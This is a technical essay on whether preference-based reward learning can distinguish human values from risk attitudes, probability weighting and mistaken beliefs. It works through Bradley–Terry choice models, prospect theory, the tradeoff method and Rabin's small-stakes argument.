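# Can preference-based reward learning separate human values from human risk attitudes?

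## Values, risk attitudes and learning from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning gives an AI system a goal without anyone writing the goal down. People compare two options, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a robot moving, and mark the one they prefer. A program then searches for a numerical score, the reward, that would explain their choices, and the system learns to maximize that reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, and list later uses in robotics, games, image generation and language models. Most people now know it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

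Choices are harder to interpret when the options have uncertain outcomes. Someone may turn down a gamble because they don't care much for the prize, because they want it but dislike the risk, because they have the odds wrong, or because they clicked carelessly. The choice looks the same in every case, and the program has only the choice to work from.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that later work adopted. A partly trained system played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers. The system trained to maximize the predicted reward, which produced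 new clips to compare. Most of the tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback.

OpenAI's researchers applied the same steps to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking broke down into pairs. (An annotator, from here on, is a person whose comparisons train a reward model.)

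Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two options, the chance that the annotator picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. With $\beta = 1$, A has a 73 percent chance of being chosen if it leads by one point and a 95 percent chance if it leads by three. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The parameter $\beta$ sets the choice noise, which is how much an annotator's answers to the same question vary. When $\beta$ is large, the annotator almost always picks the option with the higher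 score, and when it is near zero, the annotator picks each option about equally often. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that an annotator answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the scores are far apart.

The program fits $r$ by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(\beta\,[r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})])$ over all pairs. The sum depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every option does not change it, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Doubling every score while halving $\beta$ does not change it either. Most formulas in the language-model literature leave $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

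Then comes the training of the system. Write $\pi$ for its policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each answer $y$ given a prompt $x$. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalises drifting away from the model that training started from, because reward models are imperfect and a system that optimises hard against one will find the flaws. The first term is a plain average, which in a robot also runs over whatever the surroundings may do next. Each outcome's reward is weighted by the outcome's probability, so any caution towards those outcomes in the resulting behaviour has to come from the reward numbers themselves.

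Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone to finish a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) places it alongside training on example answers and training on tasks with checkable solutions. But Lambert reports that most preference tuning still relies on Bradley–Terry models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers a newer alternative, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer based on that critique. Developers also combine reward signals. In the safety training that Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) documents, a reward model's score is combined with AI judges' scores in a weighted mixture, but an answer that breaks the safety policy gets the minimum reward regardless of its other scores.

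Now suppose that option A is an action with several possible outcomes $o_i$, each with probability $p_i$. Researchers commonly assume that the annotator scores it as the average $\sum_i p_i\, r(o_i)$, the same average that the system will later maximise. If annotators do something else, the program still returns a reward function, but it is distorted. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the choice model in the fit differs from the process that produced the data. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare and serious. A learner that assumes annotators use simple averaging may end up with a reward that "conflates what users value with how they weight uncertainty".

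### How people weigh uncertain outcomes

Economists and psychologists have several rival accounts of what people do instead of simply averaging outcomes. All of them start from the lottery, an option with several possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability one half and 36 dollars otherwise has an expected value of 68 dollars, which is about what someone would average per round over a thousand plays. People do not generally value a single play at its expected value. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) illustrates this with the classic St. Petersburg paradox, in which nobody will pay an unlimited price for a gamble whose expected value is infinite.

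Expected utility theory deals with this by giving each outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its outcome utility, and averaging those numbers instead of the dollars. A lottery that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise is then worth

$$p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(y)$$

Let $u$ be the square root. The outcomes 100 and 36 have utilities 10 and 6, the average is 8, and 8 is the utility of 64 dollars for sure. That sum is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good. Since 64 is less than the expected value of 68, the person is risk averse about this lottery. Under expected utility there is only one place for risk aversion to come from, the bend in $u$: each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. (Whether a $u$ that predicts gambles also measures how much better one sure outcome is than another is a separate question.)

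As a description of people, the theory runs into a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first choice, option A is a million dollars for certain. Option B is an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second choice, option C is an 11 percent chance of a million and option D a 10 percent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take A, and most people take D. Set the utility of nothing to zero, count in millions, and write out what each preference requires:

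$$\text{A over B:}\quad u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

$$\text{D over C:}\quad 0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

The two requirements contradict each other, so no utility function produces both choices, however quickly the value of extra money declines. People who are good with numbers make these choices too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a similar pair of problems to 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones. In the first problem 68 percent preferred a sure 25,000 dollars, in the second 77 percent preferred the chance of 75,000 dollars, and 53 percent made both choices, which expected utility rules out.

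In the Allais choices, people seem to give more weight to an increase in probability from 99 to 100 percent than to one from 10 to 11 percent. A probability weighting function $w$ represents this with a curve from $w(0) = 0$ to $w(1) = 1$ that converts a stated probability into the weight it receives in a person's choices. A lottery that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise then has the value $w(p)\,u(x)$, taking $u(0) = 0$. If $u$ is linear and $w(0.5) = 0.4$, an even chance of 100 dollars is worth 40 dollars.

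With more outcomes there is a snag. If each probability goes through the curve separately, the weights need not add up to one, and the formula can then favour a lottery that is plainly worse than its rival. John Quiggin's answer in 1982 was to let an outcome's weight depend on its rank. In this theory, rank-dependent utility, the better of two outcomes gets $w(p)$ and the worse one gets the remainder:

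$$w(p)\,u(x) + [1 - w(p)]\,u(y), \qquad x \ge y$$

With the square root for $u$ and $w(0.5) = 0.4$, the earlier lottery over 100 and 36 dollars has a value of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$, which corresponds to about 58 dollars for sure. The sure amount was 64 dollars with the square root and no weighting, and it is just under 62 dollars with weighting and a linear $u$.

Tversky and Kahneman measured such a curve. They had 25 graduate students choose, over three sessions, between lotteries and series of sure amounts. For a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars the median certainty equivalent was 14 dollars, nearly three times the expected value. For a 50 percent chance it was 36 dollars and for a 95 percent chance 78. So the same people were risk seeking at long odds and risk averse at short ones. Tversky and Kahneman described the weights for gains with the formula

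$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{[\,p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\,]^{1/\gamma}}$$

and a median $\gamma$ of 0.61, which gives weights of about 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79 at those three probabilities. The answers were also noisy. When the students priced the same lottery again in a later session, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55.

The curve can explain the Allais choices, but only together with a flat utility function. On the curve, the last percentage point before certainty has a weight of about 0.09, and the step from 10 to 11 percent about 0.009. (These figures are rough, since Tversky and Kahneman found the formula a good fit only between 5 and 95 percent.) With these weights, a person would make both of the usual choices only if five million dollars had between 1.05 and 1.47 times the utility of one million.

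The full model in that paper, cumulative prospect theory, adds a reference point. People count outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, losses weigh more, and the rank-dependent formula applies to each side separately. For two gains the formula is the one above. For a lottery with a gain $x$ at probability $p$ and a loss $y$ otherwise, it is

$$w^{+}(p)\,v(x) + w^{-}(1-p)\,v(y)$$

Here $v$ replaces $u$, and $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are the curves for gains and losses. The median estimates were $v(x) = x^{0.88}$ for gains, $v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}$ for losses, and a $\gamma$ of 0.69 for the loss curve. An even chance of winning 80 dollars or losing 50 has an expected value of 15 dollars. On these estimates, the gain contributes about 20 and the loss about -32, so the person declines. The students' answers were consistent with this, since the median prize they required to risk 50 dollars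 on even odds was 101 dollars.

Tversky and Kahneman say explicitly that the value function and the weighting function jointly produce risk aversion. For an even chance of winning 100 dollars, a value function with their exponent of 0.88 and no weighting would give a certainty equivalent of 45 dollars. Their weighting function with a linear value function would give 42. Both together give 37, close to the 36 they observed.

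### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a person finds 30 dollars for sure exactly as good as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars. What has the person revealed?

One possibility is diminishing value, meaning that the person gets less out of later dollars than out of the first ones. Suppose $u(x) = x^{0.576}$ and the person weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. Then 100 dollars has a utility of about 14.2, and half of that, 7.1, is the utility of 30 dollars.

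But a person who values every dollar equally could also give this answer. If $u(x) = x$ and $w(0.5) = 0.30$, the lottery is worth $0.30 \times 100 = 30$. This person is cautious only because they pessimistically give an even chance a weight below 0.5.

The person may also have a wrong belief rather than an unusual attitude. Someone who values dollars equally, weighs probabilities at face value and thinks the real chance of winning is 30 percent (perhaps because they distrust whoever runs the lottery) will also settle on 30 dollars. Combinations of curved utility and probability weighting can explain the answer too. An exponent of 0.8 with $w(0.5) = 0.38$ fits equally well, as does every other exponent $a$ between 0.576 and 1, provided that $w(0.5) = 0.3^{a}$. Unlike the other factors, choice noise cannot explain the answer alone. In the Bradley–Terry model, noise makes a person less consistent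 on either side of the indifference point but does not move the point, which stays at 50 dollars for someone with linear $u$ and no weighting.

The explanations part ways as soon as something about the lottery changes. The table gives the certainty equivalent that each one implies.

| Lottery | Diminishing value | Pessimistic weighting | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 dollars, after proof that the odds are even | 30 | 30 | 50 |
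| 50% chance of 100 dollars, otherwise 50 dollars, no proof of the odds | 73 | 65 | 65 |
| 10% chance of 100 dollars | 2 | 19 | 10 |
| 90% chance of 100 dollars | 83 | 50 | 90 |

The last two rows need extra assumptions. The weighting column uses Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with $\gamma$ lowered to 0.43 so that the curve passes through 0.30 at one half. The belief column is calculated as if the person judges the new odds correctly. A different weighting curve would change the numbers. With $w(p) = p^{1.74}$, for example, the weighting column would match the diminishing-value column in both rows.

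An AI system that acts for this person needs to know which of the three explanations is correct. Suppose it can take a certain 45 dollars or enter the even-odds lottery. If each additional dollar is worth less to the person, it should take the 45. If the person was only wrong about the odds, the lottery is the better choice. If the person weights the odds pessimistically, the right action depends on whether the system should respect that pessimism, which is a question of ethics as well as measurement.

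Mistaking caution about risk for a decline in the value of extra money also does damage in choices that involve no risk. Suppose the system values each person's money as $u(x) = x^{0.576}$ and adds these values across people. It will then rate 30 dollars for each of two people as highly as 100 dollars for one of them, and so accept a total that is 40 dollars lower. The reverse mistake is to treat a real decline in value as a bias and remove it. A system that did this would turn down a guaranteed 45,000 dollars for an even chance of 100,000 or nothing, on behalf of someone who badly needs the 45,000.

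Suppose the robot among pedestrians learns from an annotator who weighs risks according to Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, which gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 0.11. If the annotator compares routes with a 5 percent risk of collision, a learner that assumes people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities will infer that a collision is more than twice as bad as the annotator thinks it is. The curve gives a 50 percent risk a weight of only 0.45, so if the robot later has to act under that risk, the learned reward will overstate even the annotator's own aversion to it by a factor of about two and a half. These numbers are illustrative, since the curve came from students pricing money lotteries.

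The belief explanation is especially hard to rule out with language models. An annotator comparing medical advice to operate with advice to wait usually isn't given any probabilities. A preference for waiting may reflect a dread of surgery, a reluctance to take risks with one's health, or a mistaken belief about how often the operation fails.

Identification theory can establish how far even unlimited choice data would separate values from risk attitudes. Laboratory experiments have measured utility $u$ and probability weighting $w$ separately, some of them with the tradeoff method, which chains indifferences between lotteries so that the probability weights cancel. Researchers have also used records of insurance purchases and bets to test this separation on decisions with real money at stake. Evidence closer to AI comes from simulations in which the experimenter knows the true values that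 a reward learner should recover, and from studies of real annotation data and deployed models.

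## What choices between lotteries can identify in principle

We assume for now that one person answers any number of questions from the same stable preferences, although real annotators contradict themselves and real datasets are finite. Outcome utility, or the weighting function, is identifiable if those answers and the assumed choice model, taken as true, would determine it uniquely, up to harmless rescaling. Whether they do depends mostly on the kind of question. Comparisons of lotteries are more informative than rankings of sure outcomes, and some lotteries are far more informative than others.

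### Rankings, then lotteries

A delivery robot can arrive on time, arrive late, or break the parcel, and a person ranks these outcomes from best to worst in that order. The utilities 10, 9 and 0 fit the ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order. Rankings of sure outcomes therefore determine $u$ only up to an increasing transformation.

A ranking is enough for choosing among sure outcomes. But suppose the robot could take a shortcut, with an even chance of arriving on time or breaking the parcel. The shortcut has an expected utility of 5 under both sets of numbers. Arriving late for sure has a utility of 9 under one set and 1 under the other, so the same ranking supports opposite decisions.

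Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach this conclusion for reward learners. In their setting people compare trajectories, which are records of what a system did, and a trajectory's value is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Because the value is a sum, comparisons of trajectories can contain more than a bare ranking of single steps. How much more depends on the environment. At best the comparisons fix the rewards up to scale, and at worst they fix only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noise-free comparisons are not enough for finding the best policy when actions have random results. (Noisy ones can do better, oddly, if the noise has exactly the right form.)

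Choices between lotteries supply the missing information about how far apart outcomes are in utility. We can ask a person for the probability $p$ at which a late arrival is exactly as good as a lottery that gives an on-time arrival with probability $p$ and a broken parcel otherwise. If an on-time arrival has utility 1 and a broken parcel has utility 0, then under expected utility the late arrival has utility $p$. The same question works for any other outcome in between, so lottery comparisons fix $u$ up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established this in the 1940s, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to the values of trajectories.

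The odds have to vary, though. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a learner only sees how often people take that action. Rewards of 10 and 0 for A and B explain the behavior as well as rewards of 5 and 5, since both average 5. If the odds of A later rise to 90 percent, the first pair averages 9 and the second still averages 5. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for learning from expert demonstrations. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, a reward learned under one set of odds is essentially unconstrained wherever the odds change.

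Even with varied odds, expected utility fits a single curve, $u$, to all of a person's choices. Under this theory a person is risk averse exactly when $u$ is concave, a theorem that *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025) traces to Alfred Marshall in 1890. A person may answer $p = 0.9$ because they think a late arrival is nearly as good as a punctual one, or because they think it is much worse but hate gambling with parcels. Expected utility gives the same $u$ in both cases. Economists have long disagreed about whether to call such a $u$ a measure of value.

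If the person weights probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility, the answer 0.9 shows only that $u(\text{late}) = w(0.9)$, which is one equation with two unknowns. A rich enough set of questions can identify both curves. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, proved that if rank-dependent utility is true, preferences over lotteries on a continuous range of money amounts fix $w$ completely and $u$ up to unit and zero point. The lotteries can use a limited set of probabilities, but the choices then fix $w$ only at those probabilities.

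### Questions that cannot separate the two

The most natural question about risk is not rich enough. It offers an amount $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, which has the value $w(p)\,u(x)$. Let $u(x) = x^a$ and $w(p) = p^b$. The person prefers a chance $p$ of $x$ to a chance $q$ of $y$ when

$$p^b x^a > q^b y^a$$

Take logarithms and divide by $a$:

$$\tfrac{b}{a}\ln p + \ln x \;>\; \tfrac{b}{a}\ln q + \ln y$$

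The exponents now appear only as the ratio $b/a$. A person with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ and a person with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ agree on every question of this form. One exact indifference fixes the ratio, so more questions of this form reveal nothing further about $a$ and $b$.

For the person who prices an even chance of 100 dollars at 30 dollars, $0.5^{\,b/a} = 0.3$, so $b/a$ is about 1.74. That ratio results from $a = 0.576$ and $b = 1$ under the diminishing-value explanation, and from $a = 1$ and $b = 1.74$ under the weighting explanation.

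The same problem arises for any $u$ and $w$, not only for power functions. If both are raised to the same positive power $k$, the new $w$ still runs from 0 to 1, and the value of each lottery becomes $[w(p)\,u(x)]^k$, which ranks the lotteries in the same order as before. Changing the questions so that neither option is certain does not solve the problem. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, discuss one such procedure, the lottery-equivalent method, in which people match a chance $p$ of one amount against a chance $q$ of another. They find that it reduces the distortion from probability weighting but does not remove it.

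The two explanations can be distinguished when a lottery has a second outcome above zero, as in the earlier lottery over 100 and 50 dollars, where they implied different certainty equivalents. The lottery's value is then a sum of two terms, so raising $u$ and $w$ to a common power no longer preserves the ranking of lotteries.

### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe turned this into a measurement procedure. Write $(x, p;\, y)$ for a lottery that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and $y$ otherwise. The researcher fixes $p$ and two small reference amounts, $r < R$, for the whole procedure, and picks a starting amount $x_0$ above both. For the 30-dollar person, let $p = 0.5$, $r = 10$, $R = 20$ and $x_0 = 100$.

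The opening question is which amount $x_1$ makes $(x_1, p;\, r)$ exactly as good as $(x_0, p;\, R)$. In plain terms, the person gives up 10 dollars if a coin lands tails, and says how much more than 100 dollars they would need on heads to make up for it. Under rank-dependent utility the indifference means

$$w(p)\,u(x_1) + [1 - w(p)]\,u(r) = w(p)\,u(x_0) + [1 - w(p)]\,u(R)$$

Collect the terms:

$$w(p)\,[u(x_1) - u(x_0)] = [1 - w(p)]\,[u(R) - u(r)]$$

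The researcher then puts $x_1$ in the place of $x_0$ and asks for the amount $x_2$ that makes $(x_2, p;\, r)$ exactly as good as $(x_1, p;\, R)$. The same steps give

$$w(p)\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)] = [1 - w(p)]\,[u(R) - u(r)]$$

Both equations have the same right-hand side, so their left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by $w(p)$ leaves

$$u(x_2) - u(x_1) = u(x_1) - u(x_0)$$

The probability weight cancels out, so we don't need to know it or assume a formula for it. It only has to be positive and the same in both questions. Further questions yield more amounts, each the same step in utility above the last.

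The table gives the chains for three people who each value a 50% chance of $100 at $30. Amounts are in dollars and were calculated with unrounded exponents.

| Person | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u(x) = x$, $w(0.5) = 0.30$ | 100 | 123 | 147 | 170 | 193 | 333 |
| $u(x) = x^{0.8}$, $w(0.5) = 0.38$ | 100 | 124 | 150 | 176 | 203 | 379 |
| $u(x) = x^{0.576}$, $w(0.5) = 0.50$ | 100 | 124 | 150 | 177 | 207 | 426 |

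The first step is nearly the same for both people because its size depends on $u$ and $w$ together, but how the steps grow depends on $u$ alone. With linear utility, every step is about 23 dollars. With the exponent of 0.576, the steps are about 24, 26 and 28 dollars, and they keep growing because each additional dollar adds less utility. After three steps the two people are still only 7 dollars apart, so a short chain would need very precise answers.

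Once $u$ is known, one more question gives $w(p)$. With $u$ scaled so that $u(x_0) = 0$ and $u(x_4) = 1$, the experimenter asks what sure amount is exactly as good as $(x_4, p;\, x_0)$. The lottery's value is $w(p)$, so the utility of the sure amount is also $w(p)$. The person with the exponent of 0.576 is indifferent between 150 dollars and an even chance of 207 or 100. Since 150 is $x_2$, halfway up the utility scale, $w(0.5) = 0.5$. The person with linear utility is indifferent between 128 dollars and an even chance of 193 or 100. Since 128 is 30 percent of the way from 100 to 193, $w(0.5) = 0.30$. Repeating the question with other probabilities gives the rest of the curve.

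The cancellation requires the outcome with probability $p$ to have the same rank in every lottery, and in the lotteries above it is always the better of the two. If the reference amounts lay in the middle of the chain, that outcome would be the worse one in some questions and the better one in others, so its weight would change and the division would fail. Wakker and Deneffe therefore keep $r$ and $R$ outside the range of the chain. Under cumulative prospect theory, the amounts in the chain must also be all gains or all losses.

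The same questions can expose a wrong choice model. *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing … Subjective Expected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2004) gives the example of a person who gets one amount if candidate 1 wins an election and another amount otherwise. This person is indifferent between $310 on a win with $0 otherwise, and $200 on a win with $100 otherwise. They are also indifferent between $520 on a win with $0 otherwise, and $400 on a win with $100 otherwise. So moving from $200 to $310 is as big an improvement for them as moving from $400 to $520, since each makes up for the same loss of $100.

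Under expected utility, that equality must hold whichever lotteries we use to measure it. If a different pair of lotteries implied that moving from 200 to 315 dollars matches moving from 400 to 520, then 310 and 315 dollars would have the same utility, which can't be true for someone who prefers more money to less. Köbberling and Wakker show that, for orderly and continuous preferences, expected utility holds exactly when there are no such contradictions. If contradictions appear only when the lotteries rank events differently from best to worst, rank-dependent utility fits. If they also appear when the ranking is the same, but only where an event brings a gain in one lottery and a loss in another, prospect theory fits.

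### Outcomes that nobody can fine-tune

Money suits the tradeoff method because a researcher can raise an amount dollar by dollar until the person is indifferent. Chatbot answers can't be adjusted this way, because given two answers, there may be no third that is better by the right amount.

Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, solves this by keeping the outcomes fixed and adjusting the probabilities. His examples of outcomes are health states, cars and houses, and the set can be finite. Rank the outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and let $p^*_i$ be the chance of getting $x_i$ or something better. The rank-dependent value of a lottery is then

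$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} [u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})]\, w(p^*_i)$$

For two outcomes this is the formula from the previous section in a different arrangement.

Suppose there are three answers, poor, adequate and excellent, with utilities 0, $m$ and 1. Describe a lottery by $q$, the chance of an answer that is at least adequate, and $g$, the chance of an excellent one. Its value is $m\,w(q) + (1-m)\,w(g)$. Choose a starting chance $q_0$ and two chances $g < G$, both below $q_0$. Then look for the $q_1$ that makes $(q_1, g)$ exactly as good as $(q_0, G)$, and after that for the $q_2$ that makes $(q_2, g)$ exactly as good as $(q_1, G)$. The two indifferences imply

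$$m\,[w(q_1) - w(q_0)] = (1-m)\,[w(G) - w(g)] = m\,[w(q_2) - w(q_1)]$$

Here $m$ cancels, and each step of the chain changes $w$ by the same amount. This is the tradeoff method with the roles of utility and probability weighting swapped. A chain on the chance of an excellent answer covers the low probabilities in the same way. We can then find $m$ by asking for the probability $p$ at which a guaranteed adequate answer is as good as an excellent answer with probability $p$ and a poor one otherwise. At that probability, $m = w(p)$.

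For this to work, a person's choices must satisfy probability trade-off consistency, the central condition in Abdellaoui, which is explained there with the Allais choices. Most people in that example give up a 10 percent chance of five million to raise their chance of at least one million from 99 to 100 percent, but not to raise it from 10 to 11 percent. Since the sacrifice is the same, the step from 99 to 100 has more impact. The condition requires that the person never reverse this order when choosing between any other pair of lotteries, over any outcomes.

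Rank-dependent utility holds if and only if preferences satisfy this condition, rank all lotteries consistently, always favor better chances, and are continuous. With at least three outcomes of different rank, $w$ is unique and $u$ is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. Two outcomes are too few, because everyone takes the lottery with the higher chance of the better outcome. In a small test that Abdellaoui ran with Bertrand Munier, the answers of 36 subjects were consistent with the condition.

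In principle, $u$ can be separated from $w$ for text too, but annotators would have to compare lotteries over answers, such as an 80 percent chance that the user receives one text and a 20 percent chance of another. OpenAI's contractors ranked finished answers with no probabilities attached. Without noise, such rankings identify only the order of the answers' utilities.

### Unknown odds

Most real decisions come without stated probabilities, but the tradeoff method still works if an event $A$, such as "the operation succeeds", replaces $p$ in every question. The event's weight, $W(A)$, cancels just as $w(p)$ did, so a researcher can recover $u$ without learning how likely the person thinks $A$ is. Wakker and Deneffe point out that even the word "probably" can replace $p$, if it has the same weight for the person throughout.

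But $W(A)$ depends on both how likely the person thinks A is and how they treat likelihoods. The chain therefore can't distinguish two of the explanations for the 30-dollar answer. The pessimist and the person with the mistaken belief both have linear utility and give winning a weight of 0.30, so both produce the chain 100, 123, 147, 170. A bet on the other side of the coin would distinguish them. To win 100 dollars if the coin lands the other way, the pessimist would again pay 30 dollars, while the person with the mistaken belief would pay 70.

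A more general way to split the mixture is to compare the event with known odds. Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004), writes the weight of an event as $W(A) = w(F(A))$. To find $F(A)$, the researcher finds the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between winning a prize if A happens and winning the same prize with a known chance $p$. The prize and the curve $w$ are the same for both options, so $F(A) = p$. The pessimist matches the coin with a 50 percent draw, and the mistaken person matches it with a 30 percent draw. The method requires a draw whose odds the person trusts.

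Even then, $F$ need not reflect belief alone. In a thought experiment from 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People typically prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. They therefore treat a bet on red from the unknown urn as equivalent to a bet with a known chance below 50 percent, and they do the same for black, even though the probabilities of red and black must add up to 100 percent. As Wakker notes, $F$ may then combine belief with a dislike of the source of the uncertainty. That dislike may be suspicion, since someone has evidently kept the mix secret.

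Choices between lotteries also can't identify a person's probabilities when the value of an outcome depends on whether an event $A$ occurs. For example, a patient may need money more if an operation fails. The value of a gamble that pays $x$ if $A$ occurs and $y$ otherwise is then $P(A)\,u_A(x) + P(\text{not }A)\,u_{\text{not }A}(y)$, where $P$ is the person's belief. If we halve $P(A)$, double $u_A$, and rescale $u_{\text{not }A}$ to offset the change in $P(\text{not }A)$, the person's choices stay the same. Wakker and Deneffe show that the tradeoff method still recovers the shape of each utility function. However, the relative scale of the two functions remains unidentified, and so do the probabilities.

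Reward learners meet beliefs in a further place. An annotator who compares two clips that stop midway has to guess what would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models the comparison as the rewards seen so far plus a value for the state in which the clip ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The term $V$ represents what the annotator expects after the clip ends. The proof that preferences of this form determine $r$ up to unit and zero point starts with clips that end in the same state. These clips have the same $V$, so it cancels, much as the weights do in the tradeoff method. The model adds the terms without a weighting function.

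### Unknown reference points and mixed crowds

Loss aversion can also explain the 30-dollar answer. Suppose the person already regards the sure 30 dollars as theirs. The lottery then looks like an even chance of gaining 70 dollars or losing 30. With linear value and no probability weighting, the person is indifferent if losses count about 2.3 times ($70/30$) as much as gains, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25. If the person instead measures gains and losses from zero, neither option contains a loss, so we can't infer anything about loss aversion from the answer.

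An analyst must know a person's reference point to tell gains from losses, and so to ask separate questions about gains, losses and mixtures of the two. If the reference point shifts undetectably from question to question, more questions of the same kind will not show how heavily the person weighs losses.

The discussion so far has concerned one person who answers many questions. A preference dataset usually pools many people who each answer a few, and the analyst sees only the share who chose each option. If half the annotators choose the riskier option in each of two questions, the same people may have done so both times, or the two halves may not overlap at all.

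Under expected utility this does not matter, because a full enough set of shares implies the missing overlaps. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the shares then reveal the distribution of preferences in the population. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that, for lotteries over three prizes, this result does not hold in general when people depart from expected utility. It does hold for one alternative, weighted utility, if everyone also prefers better chances. The paper does not cover rank-dependent utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) extends the question to theories that include disappointment aversion. The favorable results about a single person therefore may not carry over to pooled data.

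### Rabin's argument from small stakes

*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that under expected utility, if $u$ is a function of total wealth, the diminishing value of money cannot explain caution about small bets. Economists routinely attribute caution to this diminishing value.

If someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11, then gaining the 11 dollars must add no more utility than losing the 10 would take away. On average, each of the next 11 dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. The person would also refuse the bet when 11 dollars richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least the same factor over the following 11 dollars, and this repeats as wealth rises. Rabin calculates that the 220th extra dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much as a dollar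 the person has now, and the 880th at most 1/2,000.

Adding up all the blocks of 11 dollars gives a ceiling on what any prize can be worth, counted in the value of one of the person's last 10 dollars:

$$11\left[\tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^3 + \dots\right] = 110$$

Losing 110 dollars lowers the person's utility by at least as much as any gain could raise it, because each dollar is worth at least as much to them as the next one. They must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 110 dollars or winning any sum, however large. With a tighter calculation, Rabin gets the same result for a loss of 100 dollars.

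The theorem assumes only that $u$ is increasing and concave. Someone who always refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110 must refuse to risk 1,000 for any prize. Someone who always refuses to risk 1,000 to win 1,050 must refuse to risk 20,000 for any prize. The refusals don't have to continue at every level of wealth. If a person refuses to risk 100 to win 105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars, then at 340,000 they must refuse to risk 4,000 to win 635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the large bets, although plenty of people would refuse the small ones.

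With $u(x) = x^{0.576}$, diminishing value explains the 30-dollar answer only if the curve applies to the prize alone, as if the person started from nothing each time. If the curve applied to everything they own, and they owned 10,000 dollars, an even chance of winning 100 dollars would be worth about 49.95 dollars to them.

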